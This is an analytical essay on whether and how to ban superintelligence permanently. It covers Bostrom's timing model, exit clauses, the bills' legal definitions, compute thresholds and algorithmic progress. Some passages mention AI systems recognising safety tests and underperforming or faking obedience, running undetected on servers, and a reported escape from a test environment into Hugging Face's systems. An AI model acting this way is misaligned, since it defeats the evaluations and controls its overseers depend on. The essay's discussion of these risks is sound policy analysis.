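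### What would never building it cost?

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only people who are alive now, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the system immediately kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

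(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The very long lives drive this result. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time, so that a delay saves some people from a failed launch while others die of ordinary causes. In the simplest version, the best time to wait is

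t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the initial risk of extinction, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the initial risk is 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, after which the risk is still about 19%. Most of the waits in Bostrom's basic model are shorter than ten years.

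In the model, believing that nobody will ever verify safety is not enough to justify a permanent ban. If research cannot reduce the risk, waiting gains nothing, so the best choice is to launch immediately when the risk is below 97% and never to launch when it is above. To justify a permanent ban in the model, its advocates therefore have to be nearly certain of extinction.

Several of Bostrom's assumptions favour speed. Narrow AI and ordinary medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence, and he accepts that this would change the answer. He writes that launching in 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. When he assumes that each extra year of life matters less than the one before, the best wait is somewhat longer, but the overall pattern is the same. When he adds safety tests, a system with a 95% risk of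 catastrophe passes only one test in 20. A system that could recognise a test would pass far more often, as the Bayes example shows, so the model probably overstates what people would learn from testing.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also points out that people care about future generations, which Bostrom's calculation omits. Requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he thinks goes a bit too far, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could change its mind, so this too is a condition for building superintelligence rather than a reason to rule it out forever.

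Bostrom doesn't present the calculation as a policy. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that any overall judgement about the best timing would have to include other factors. The largest is the interests of people not yet born.

### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had made nearly the opposite case. He estimated that the stars in our galactic supercluster could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of a billion-year future, which is as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million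 years.

That conclusion favours a very long halt, but it also makes a permanent ban look terrible. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanent stagnation would fit this definition even if everyone lived comfortably. But his 2003 argument concerns advanced technology in general, so a permanent ban on superintelligence would be an existential disaster only if people could not achieve most of their potential without superintelligence.

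The answer depends partly on how good a future without superintelligence would be. Suppose that such a future is worth a fraction f of one with aligned superintelligence, that misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction, which is worth nothing, and that there are no other dangers. Building then has a higher expected value than never building whenever the chance of alignment is greater than f. A 5% chance is enough if f is 1%, but the chance must exceed 90% if f is 90%. In both cases, waiting is better still if research might improve the odds and people remain free to build later.

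Waiting has its own dangers, which the figure of ten million years leaves out. According to a *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "High Risk, Low Reward", the future will probably be short if the risk of extinction stays high in every century, so removing this century's risk is worth much less than Bostrom's reasoning implies. Ten million years contain 100,000 centuries. If war, disease and other dangers had only a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity in each century, humanity would almost certainly be extinct before the delay ended. In *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs these background dangers against the danger of the launch itself. In this model, the best time to launch is when safety research no longer improves the odds faster than the background dangers reduce them. Binder was surprised by how easily AI risks of a few percent could be a rational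 gamble.

So the answer depends on whose lives are counted. If only people alive today count, the calculation usually favours waiting some years, and it favours never building superintelligence only if extinction is nearly certain. If everyone who might ever live counts, it favours a much longer wait, and it favours never building only if people could live almost as well without superintelligence or if no amount of research would improve the odds enough. An advocate of a permanent ban could reject both calculations and hold that nobody may risk other people's lives for any benefit. But people expose one another to small risks of death whenever they drive or fly, so this principle has to allow risks below some limit, and the risk from some future system might fall below it.

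### The value of keeping the option

A permanent ban would give up what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Developers who wait can still build later, but they cannot restore the land once they have built. Waiting therefore has extra value, because whoever decides later will know more. This value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

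Launching a superintelligence would be about as irreversible as a decision can be, which is a strong reason not to build one now. Irreversibility also counts against a permanent ban, to the extent that the ban really is permanent. Someone who is 90% sure that nobody will ever verify safety still sees a 10% chance that somebody will, and a ban that can be lifted would allow superintelligence to be built in that case.

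Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Ball claims that people can learn whether superintelligence is safe only by building much of it. If he is right, the assumption fails here. A ban that stopped all such work would yield little information, so keeping the option open would be worth less. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest in the first months after developers have a system ready to launch, when they can study the system itself. Waiting also involves irreversible losses, since people who die during the halt never benefit from what others learn.

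An exit from the ban also carries a risk, because somebody may use it wrongly. Suppose an exit gives a 10% chance of one day building a safe superintelligence, and a disaster would be five times as bad as success would be good. The exit is then worth having only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Supporters of conditional and permanent bans may agree about the science and still disagree about whether an exit meets that condition.

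### Would people open the exit too early or too late?

People who want a ban with no exit expect that any condition for lifting it would come under constant pressure. A company that stood to earn vast sums from superintelligence would pay for studies showing that the condition had been met, lobby the officials who judged them and offer those officials jobs. A government that feared a rival would want to believe the studies. Supporters of lifting the ban would have to win only once. If each review had a 1% chance of wrongly declaring success, the chance of at least one wrong declaration would be about 63% after 100 reviews. A wrong refusal, by contrast, could be corrected at the next review.

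Bostrom has the opposite worry. Among the many ways he thinks a halt could go wrong, a brief moratorium could become a "permaban". He compares the officials in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. On each launch date, the immediate danger would seem larger than the distant benefit, so the officials would postpone again. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but that it could happen under a single dominant country or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Tighter global enforcement therefore makes a ban less likely to end too early and more likely to end too late.

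Legislators can repeal an ordinary statute even if it has no exit clause, and if the text sets no safety standard, they can do so without claiming that anyone has met one. A clause that requires strong evidence, judged by people with nothing to gain, could make a careless repeal harder to defend. But companies would also know exactly what they had to appear to have achieved. Which effect is larger depends on the wording and on who judges, but conditions with no clear test, like those in the 2025 statement, offer the least protection because anyone can claim to have met them.

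Research aimed at satisfying an exit condition might itself be dangerous. Connor Leahy (2026), in *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, supposes that somebody has a workable plan for a superintelligence that people can control. Carrying out the plan would teach the developers how to build superintelligence in general. Leahy thinks an uncontrolled version is vastly easier to build and lies on the same technical path, so the developers would be able to build it first. They might do so by accident, or somebody who left the project or read its papers might build it. He concludes that a global ban with powerful enforcement must be in place before anyone starts work on a safe version.

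Some readers challenged this in the comments. One argued that developers have to solve control anyway to make a system useful, since GPT-3.5 improved on GPT-3 mainly because its makers had trained it to pursue users' goals. That is a fair description of weak systems, but it is little evidence about one that could fake obedience. A commenter from a leading AI company thought the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence as long as safe ones had most of the computing power. Others replied that attacking can take far fewer resources than defending, and that the unsafe system might be the company's own, running undetected on its servers.

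Leahy's argument supports starting with a ban but leaves open what should follow. One commenter saw the ban as time to write a "textbook" on safe superintelligence, and would end it once building a safe one was about as easy as building an unsafe one. But if the research for the textbook also taught people to build the unsafe kind, a strict ban would have to forbid that research, and nobody could ever meet the condition for ending the ban. A conditional ban avoids this problem only if some safety research reveals little about how to make systems more capable, or if a closely guarded institution does the dangerous research.

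Governments don't have to resolve any of this before they agree to a ban. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise leaders to decide first whether to rush ahead, and to leave for later what humanity should do with a safe superintelligence if it ever has one. They call the later question a trap for now because it encourages countries to race for superintelligence as a prize. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, also thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, since it is in no government's interest to build a technology that could strip every state of its sovereignty.

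This is good advice for getting signatures, because a government that expects the ban to last 30 years can sign the same treaty as one that expects it to last forever. But the drafters still have to decide whether to include an exit clause, and the disagreement would return as soon as a party proposed lifting the ban. By then the parties would at least know more about whether anyone could verify safety.

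### Which goals should it have?

Some people would oppose building a superintelligence even if it reliably did whatever its operators wanted. People want incompatible things, and nobody has shown which of their goals are right. With weak tools, moral mistakes do limited damage, and later generations can correct them, as they did when they abolished slavery. A superintelligence might carry out its operators' mistakes everywhere and prevent anyone from undoing them. On this view, nobody should build one until people know which goals to give it.

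Better control of superintelligence makes one version of this worry worse. *The perpetual technological cage* describes a future in which companies in the United States or China solve alignment and their governments then limit technological progress in every other country forever. One reader doubted that a superintelligence would take orders from any government. If it refused, the danger would be the familiar one of misalignment, but if it obeyed, even a perfect safety review would not protect countries that had no superintelligence of their own.

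Yudkowsky has proposed an answer called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what all living people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes converged. *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as one possible default that people who disagree might settle on. The approach would spare developers from choosing a morality, but they would still have to choose how to extrapolate people's wishes and whose wishes to include.

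Whether moral uncertainty supports a permanent ban depends on how much agreement the ban's advocates demand. Philosophers have disagreed about ethics for more than two thousand years, so a ban that lasted until they agreed would probably never end. Advocates could instead demand only a system that lets people reverse its decisions and keep arguing about their goals. Developers might meet that demand much sooner, but they would have to show that the system would let people overrule it, which requires the same kind of verification as before.

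## Where would the law draw the line between permitted AI and superintelligence?

A law against superintelligence must specify which systems engineers may still build. Drafters have tried four approaches: comparing a system's performance with that of humans, assessing how much harm it could do, measuring the computation behind it, and forbidding abilities or activities that lead towards superintelligence. Two bills introduced in September 2026 each combine several of these. Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted (Mondaq, 2026).

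The exact wording of the American bill matters because of its penalties. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Ganglani (2026) explains in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a court could order a company to dissolve, whereas the European Union's AI Act stops at fines of 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. Everyday usage would not help a judge decide who had broken the law. According to Common Dreams, Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so a judge might read an undefined ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI in general.

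### Performance against humans

Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of the American bill, narrowed their definition during September. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "across most domains" instead. The bill's text is close to the later version. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrases it as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

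Dropping "match" moves the line from AGI to something above it, and the difference may already matter. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If it does, the first summary would forbid Astra, but the later wording might not. Ganglani thinks no model on the market comes close to meeting the definition, and points out that the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. But under the bill, a system would only have to beat people in most domains, so it could meet the definition while still failing badly in others.

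"Most" also depends on how the regulator divides human thought into tasks. Suppose a system beats people at 60 tasks on a list of 100. If the regulator adds 30 tasks at which people still win, the system leads on only 60 of 130, or 46%, and becomes legal without having changed. "Human" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean an average adult, the best specialist in each field or a team of specialists. The usual definition of superintelligence requires an advantage at essentially all tasks, so even the later wording would forbid systems well short of superintelligence.

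The first summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden performance, but the press release omits these words. A user can turn a chatbot into an agent with a short program that lets it use other software, and the agent can do things that the chatbot alone could not. Without the omitted words, a company could sell a system just below the line and leave its customers to modify it so that it crosses the line, but including them would mean a developer would have to foresee every easy modification.

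### Capacity for harm

The American bill has a separate test for danger, so a system can fall under the ban without outperforming humans in most domains. The Los Angeles Times reports that the test covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Ganglani says a narrow model that can design a pathogen would arguably qualify. This is plausible under the press release, which mentions only capabilities "to destroy or disempower humanity". It is less plausible if the system must also be able to plan and execute the attack, because a design tool can do neither.

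The first summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. The September release keeps "overthrowing" but drops "undermining". The change matters because a program that wrote very effective propaganda might undermine a government while being far from superintelligent.

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence solely by the harm it could do, as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Supporters present this as a matter of sovereignty, and Pinsent Masons quotes a description of superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The definition has the advantage of not depending on how clever the system is or how it was built.

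The definition might still cover systems far below superintelligence, mainly because of the word "circumvent". According to Mondaq, OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A somewhat better hacking system might get past the controls of a police force or a power-grid regulator. If it could seriously damage national security by doing so, it would meet the definition even if it was poor at everything else.

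Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer the answer from tests of hacking, persuasion and planning, and the system might recognise those tests and underperform. MIRI's draft treaty combines the two American tests, defining superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. That definition is narrower and closer to what pessimists fear but no easier to apply, which is one reason the draft relies on limits on computation.

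### Computation used

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. For the usual kind of language model, the standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments from which the model learns. An inspector can compare the estimate with the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they need about 29 days to reach 10^25.

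The American bill would pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which its section-by-section summary defines as those trained using at least 10^25 operations. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

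Companies passed 10^25 FLOP years ago. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and by June 2025 it had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1. The pause would therefore stop work at roughly the point where Stop AI wants its permanent ban to begin. That threshold makes sense if the aim is to halt all frontier development while officials write rules. The bill doesn't use it to define superintelligence, and it would make little sense as a definition.

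Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban training a system with more than 10^27 FLOP, or running one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, until governments agreed internationally to lift the caps. A limit on training alone would miss systems that become more capable after training by computing for longer or in more copies.

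The law would have to define whether copies of a model working together count as one system, because that determines how strict the running limit is. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the limit would allow about 500 million tokens a second. A single copy would produce far fewer, but all the copies that a large company runs might come close.

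Aguirre would regulate systems below his caps by three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without human direction), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the danger comes from the combination. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled but does only one kind of task, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general and skilled but acts little on its own. Systems strong in all three would face the strictest licensing and liability. Since users can add autonomy to a model with a short program, a regulator would have to judge the model by what people can easily turn it into, much as the first Senate summary proposed.

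### Forbidden traits

The American bill also forbids systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including being able to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these characteristics, even inside a company.

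In the American bill, a "precursor" is something a finished system can do, but in the British bill it is a resource or input that somebody could use to develop superintelligence, which could include a large stock of chips. The British authorities would monitor and restrict precursors so that they did not materially contribute to its development. This approach gives officials more room to permit ordinary uses, but companies would have less idea in advance of what they may do.

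In November 2026, Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the American list would outlaw AI that people already use. Much of his evidence comes from the sponsors, who said in their September release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen writes that lawyers could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

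A court could read the clause more narrowly. Automating "the process" of AI research might mean automating all of it, from choosing the question to judging the result, so a model that only writes most of the code would stay legal. The text does little to clarify this, because it mentions "recursive self-improvement", which means AI repeatedly designing better AI, only once and doesn't define it. Ganglani notes that even automated hyperparameter search, in which ordinary software tries out different training settings, is a weak form of such self-improvement.

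The sponsors accept much of what Schlangen describes. Casar said in the September release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summaries, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model once they were removed. That seems inconsistent with a ban on possession, unless the department grants time for the removal. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone should be a priority for the new Congress, but when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred back to the existing bill.

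Schlangen's objection to the criminal penalties may be harder to answer. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The sponsors describe AI as a technology that "nobody can fully predict or control". A prosecutor could use that description against any developer who trained a large model and found afterwards that it could deceive people.

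### Three test cases

Three examples make the differences between the definitions easier to see. The first is a model that predicts protein structure, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which Epoch AI estimates took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. The second is a frontier general model of late 2026, such as Astra. The third is a small model made by distillation, which means training it to imitate a large one.

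In January 2025, DeepSeek openly distilled its R1 model by training six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. It reported that one with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training that model on them once would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the American bill's trigger. DeepSeek started from a model that Alibaba had already trained with roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the total is still below 10^25.

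| Where the line falls | Protein-structure model | Frontier general model, late 2026 | Small model that imitates a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range (first Senate summary) | Allowed | Forbidden if it amounts to AGI | Forbidden if it keeps enough of the large model's ability |
| Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks (S. 5493) | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed, unless the large model is well over the line |
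| Can plan and execute humanity's disempowerment (S. 5493) | Allowed | Allowed on present evidence | Allowed on present evidence |
| Can defeat human authorities and seriously damage national security (UK bill) | Allowed | Arguable, because it can hack | Arguable if it can hack as well |
| 10^25 operations in training (pause in S. 5493) | Allowed | Paused | Usually allowed |
| 10^27 in training, or 10^20 per second in use (Aguirre) | Allowed | Depends on figures that companies keep secret | Allowed |
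| Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined (Aguirre) | Light rules | Strictest rules | Strict rules if users can run it as an agent |
| Any one precursor trait (S. 5493) | Possibly forbidden | Forbidden, if the sponsors describe today's models correctly | Forbidden if it has one trait |

The protein model looks like the easiest case, and the list of traits is the only line in the table that could ban it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported using protein-design software to rewrite known toxins so that some escaped DNA suppliers' checks on orders. They used structure prediction to estimate which altered toxins would keep their shape. A strict reading of the weapons trait could therefore cover a tool that biologists use every day to study disease. A low compute threshold could also block biology models. EvolutionaryScale trained its protein model ESM3 with slightly more than 10^24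 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. MIRI's draft treaty does, however, allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

A compute threshold can forbid a large model but permit a smaller copy that is nearly as capable, because distillation copies ability without repeating most of the computation that produced it. To address this, the preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the computation that developers spend on generating artificial training data, and a bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to produce. Counting all of the large model's computation toward the small model's total would go too far, because the law would then treat a student's toy program trained on a chatbot's answers as a frontier system.

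The lines differ most in how they treat the frontier model, so legislators have to decide what they want there. A permanent ban on everything with a precursor trait might forbid the best current systems forever. A ban on systems able to disempower humanity would permit them until somebody showed that they had that ability, which might be too late. The combination in the American bill is meant to stop developers between these points, but it depends heavily on the trait list, whose limits are the least certain.

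### What a permanent law needs

A crude line is more acceptable in a short pause than in a permanent ban. If a training-compute limit of 10^25 operations stopped some harmless models during a one-year pause, their developers would lose a year, and few developers could find and exploit a technical loophole before the pause ended. A permanent ban with the same limit would forbid those harmless models for good and give developers unlimited time to find a loophole.

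The line must also hold for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Counting operations makes sense for digital chips, but it has no obvious meaning for analogue hardware or for computers made of living nerve cells. Better methods would also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Comparing AI with humans avoids these problems, but people might enhance their own minds, so a system that exceeded humans in 2026 might fall below the line in 2226.

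The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a treaty can cover techniques developed after it was written. It applies to biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it already covered weapons made with genetic engineering, which developed soon afterwards. A ban on superintelligence could likewise define the system by what it can do, regardless of how it was made, as both bills partly do. But the convention uses purpose to distinguish a weapon from a vaccine laboratory, which is little help with superintelligence because pessimists fear a disaster that the builders never intended.

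Broad definitions are risky in a law that carries long prison sentences, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to tell people what it forbids. Drug law has faced this problem since chemists began altering molecules to stay off the list of banned substances. Congress responded in 1986 by also covering drugs "substantially similar" to those on the list. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it so. The Sanders-Casar bill would require proof only of recklessness, a lower standard, and its definitions are probably harder to apply than a comparison of two molecules.

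Instead of using broad words, a law could set a precise line and have a regulator keep it up to date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can change this threshold as methods improve, and it can also designate a dangerous model below it. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk. These rules let the Commission cover a dangerous distilled model and exempt a harmless large one. In the United States, Congress would have to grant such powers clearly, because since 2024 courts have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

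A regulator with the power to tighten a definition can usually loosen it too. If the new department could decide what "most domains" means, a secretary who favoured superintelligence could legalise it without a vote in Congress, so the ban would not really be permanent. Fixing the definition in the statute protects against this, but it also preserves the drafters' mistakes, and legislators in 2026 know very little about the systems a permanent ban would have to cover.

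The law could combine the two approaches, with Congress defining the central prohibition by capability and the department setting the measurable triggers, such as operations and test scores. Prison sentences would then apply to people who knowingly crossed a published trigger or deliberately built the forbidden system, so engineers would know what was illegal. To keep a sympathetic regulator from weakening the ban, the law could let the department tighten the triggers on its own but require a vote in Congress to relax them. But harmless relaxations, such as an exemption for a very large protein model, would also have to wait for Congress.

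## How quickly would cheaper computing and better algorithms weaken a ban?

A law that limits training runs to a fixed number of FLOP restricts AI development less each year. Better hardware lowers the price of each operation, and researchers find ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, mainly through better training methods and data. Researchers call this second process algorithmic progress.

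Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a forbidden training run and carry it out with less equipment, though the run remains illegal. Better algorithms let developers build more capable systems without crossing the compute threshold. If the law also defined superintelligence by what it can do, a superintelligence trained below the threshold would still be illegal, but officials would have lost their best early warning.

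### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking the least computation anyone has used to train a model to a given level of ability. Anson Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate in 2024. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. Their study covered only pre-training, the first stage of training, and not the later stages in which developers now teach models to reason.

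Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate at about 6x a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and finds 16x or 60x, depending on the averaging method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review of this research, gives a best guess of 10x. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the rate at roughly 3x or 4x.

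| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | 16x or 60x in past data, 20x expected for the next year | 2x to 200x for the next year |
| Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, so researchers have few models to compare. In MIRI's data, the rate of improvement was about 2x a year at one level of ability and about 30,000x at another. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Extending that one comparison over a year would give a 240-million-fold improvement (about 5^12).

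The high figures may overstate progress. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on the standard tests, and that reasoning models need less computing in training partly because they use more when people run them. The economist Parker Whitfill criticised the 2024 study for assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original figure.

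MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can cheaply reproduce an ability that somebody first reached at great expense. Followers have an advantage because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the first system's answers. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the first one would depend on progress at the frontier, which is harder to measure and may be slower.

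Catch-up progress does matter for systems that existed before a ban. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. One of those readers forecast that within a year somebody would match its test score using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid DeepSeek's run but allow the forecast one.

### Closing a 10,000-fold gap

Suppose that, with today's methods, training a superintelligence would take 10,000 times as much computation as the law permits. Nobody knows the true number, so this is only an illustration. If the permitted amount stays fixed and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a gap of size G closes after

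T = ln(G) / ln(g) years.

The table gives the results for four rates and for a second gap 100 times larger. The last column shows how far a 10^24 FLOP threshold would have to fall in ten years to stay as strict as it was at the start.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 10,000-fold gap closes in | 1,000,000-fold gap closes in | Equally strict threshold after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 5 years | 8 years | 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP |
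| 3x | 8 years | 13 years | 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 1.3x | 35 years | 53 years | 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1.1x | 97 years | 145 years | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

The rate of progress affects when the gap closes much more than the size of the gap does. If progress is 3x a year, underestimating the gap by a factor of 100 makes the predicted closing date only four years too early, but slowing progress from 3x to 1.1x a year delays closing by almost 90 years.

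If efficiency keeps improving at any steady rate, every gap eventually closes, so a permanent ban would need progress to slow down and keep slowing. Suppose efficiency starts out improving by 3x a year, and the pace, measured in powers of ten per year, halves every five years. All future gains together would then come to about 2,800x, so the 10,000-fold gap would never close. If the pace halved every six years instead, the gap would close in about 30 years. Nobody can forecast the pace of research accurately enough to tell these two cases apart.

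### What a large run would cost in 20 years

The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* that it halved about every two and a half years for graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most AI models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in two years. A reasonable round estimate for the full price of such a run today, including electricity, networking and staff, is $1 million.

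| Years from now | Price halves every 2 years | Every 2.5 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 5 | $177,000 | $250,000 | $315,000 |
| 10 | $31,000 | $63,000 | $99,000 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $3,900 | $9,800 |

A run 10,000 times larger would cost about $10 billion today, which only governments and the richest companies could afford. At the middle rate, it would cost about $39 million in 20 years, even if algorithms never improved. If efficiency also improved by 1.3x a year, developers would need 190 times fewer operations by then, and the same capability would cost about $200,000. Even fairly slow progress in both hardware and algorithms could let a small company afford a project that only a giant one can fund now.

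### Would a ban slow these trends?

All these rates come from years when companies could spend as much as they liked on AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and if that continued, the largest runs of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's. A threshold would end this growth among developers who obeyed it. It might also slow algorithmic progress, if researchers need ever larger experiments to make discoveries.

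*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the efficiency gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain at that scale, and they estimated from other studies that the remaining ones added less than another 10-fold.

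They attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

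If researchers could train only very small models, these results suggest that efficiency would improve by less than 100x in 11 years, or about 1.5x a year at most. At that rate, the 10,000-fold gap would take at least 22 years to close. But a threshold of 10^24 FLOP allows far larger runs. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that efficiency at 10^23 FLOP improved by about 2.2x a year, which would close the gap in less than 12 years. A lower threshold might therefore also slow the research that would weaken the ban.

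This evidence has serious weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million weights, and they extended the trend by about five powers of ten to draw conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of recent progress. Developers now filter their data carefully and train small models on the answers of large ones. A ban on large training runs would not stop these practices if people could still use existing large models.

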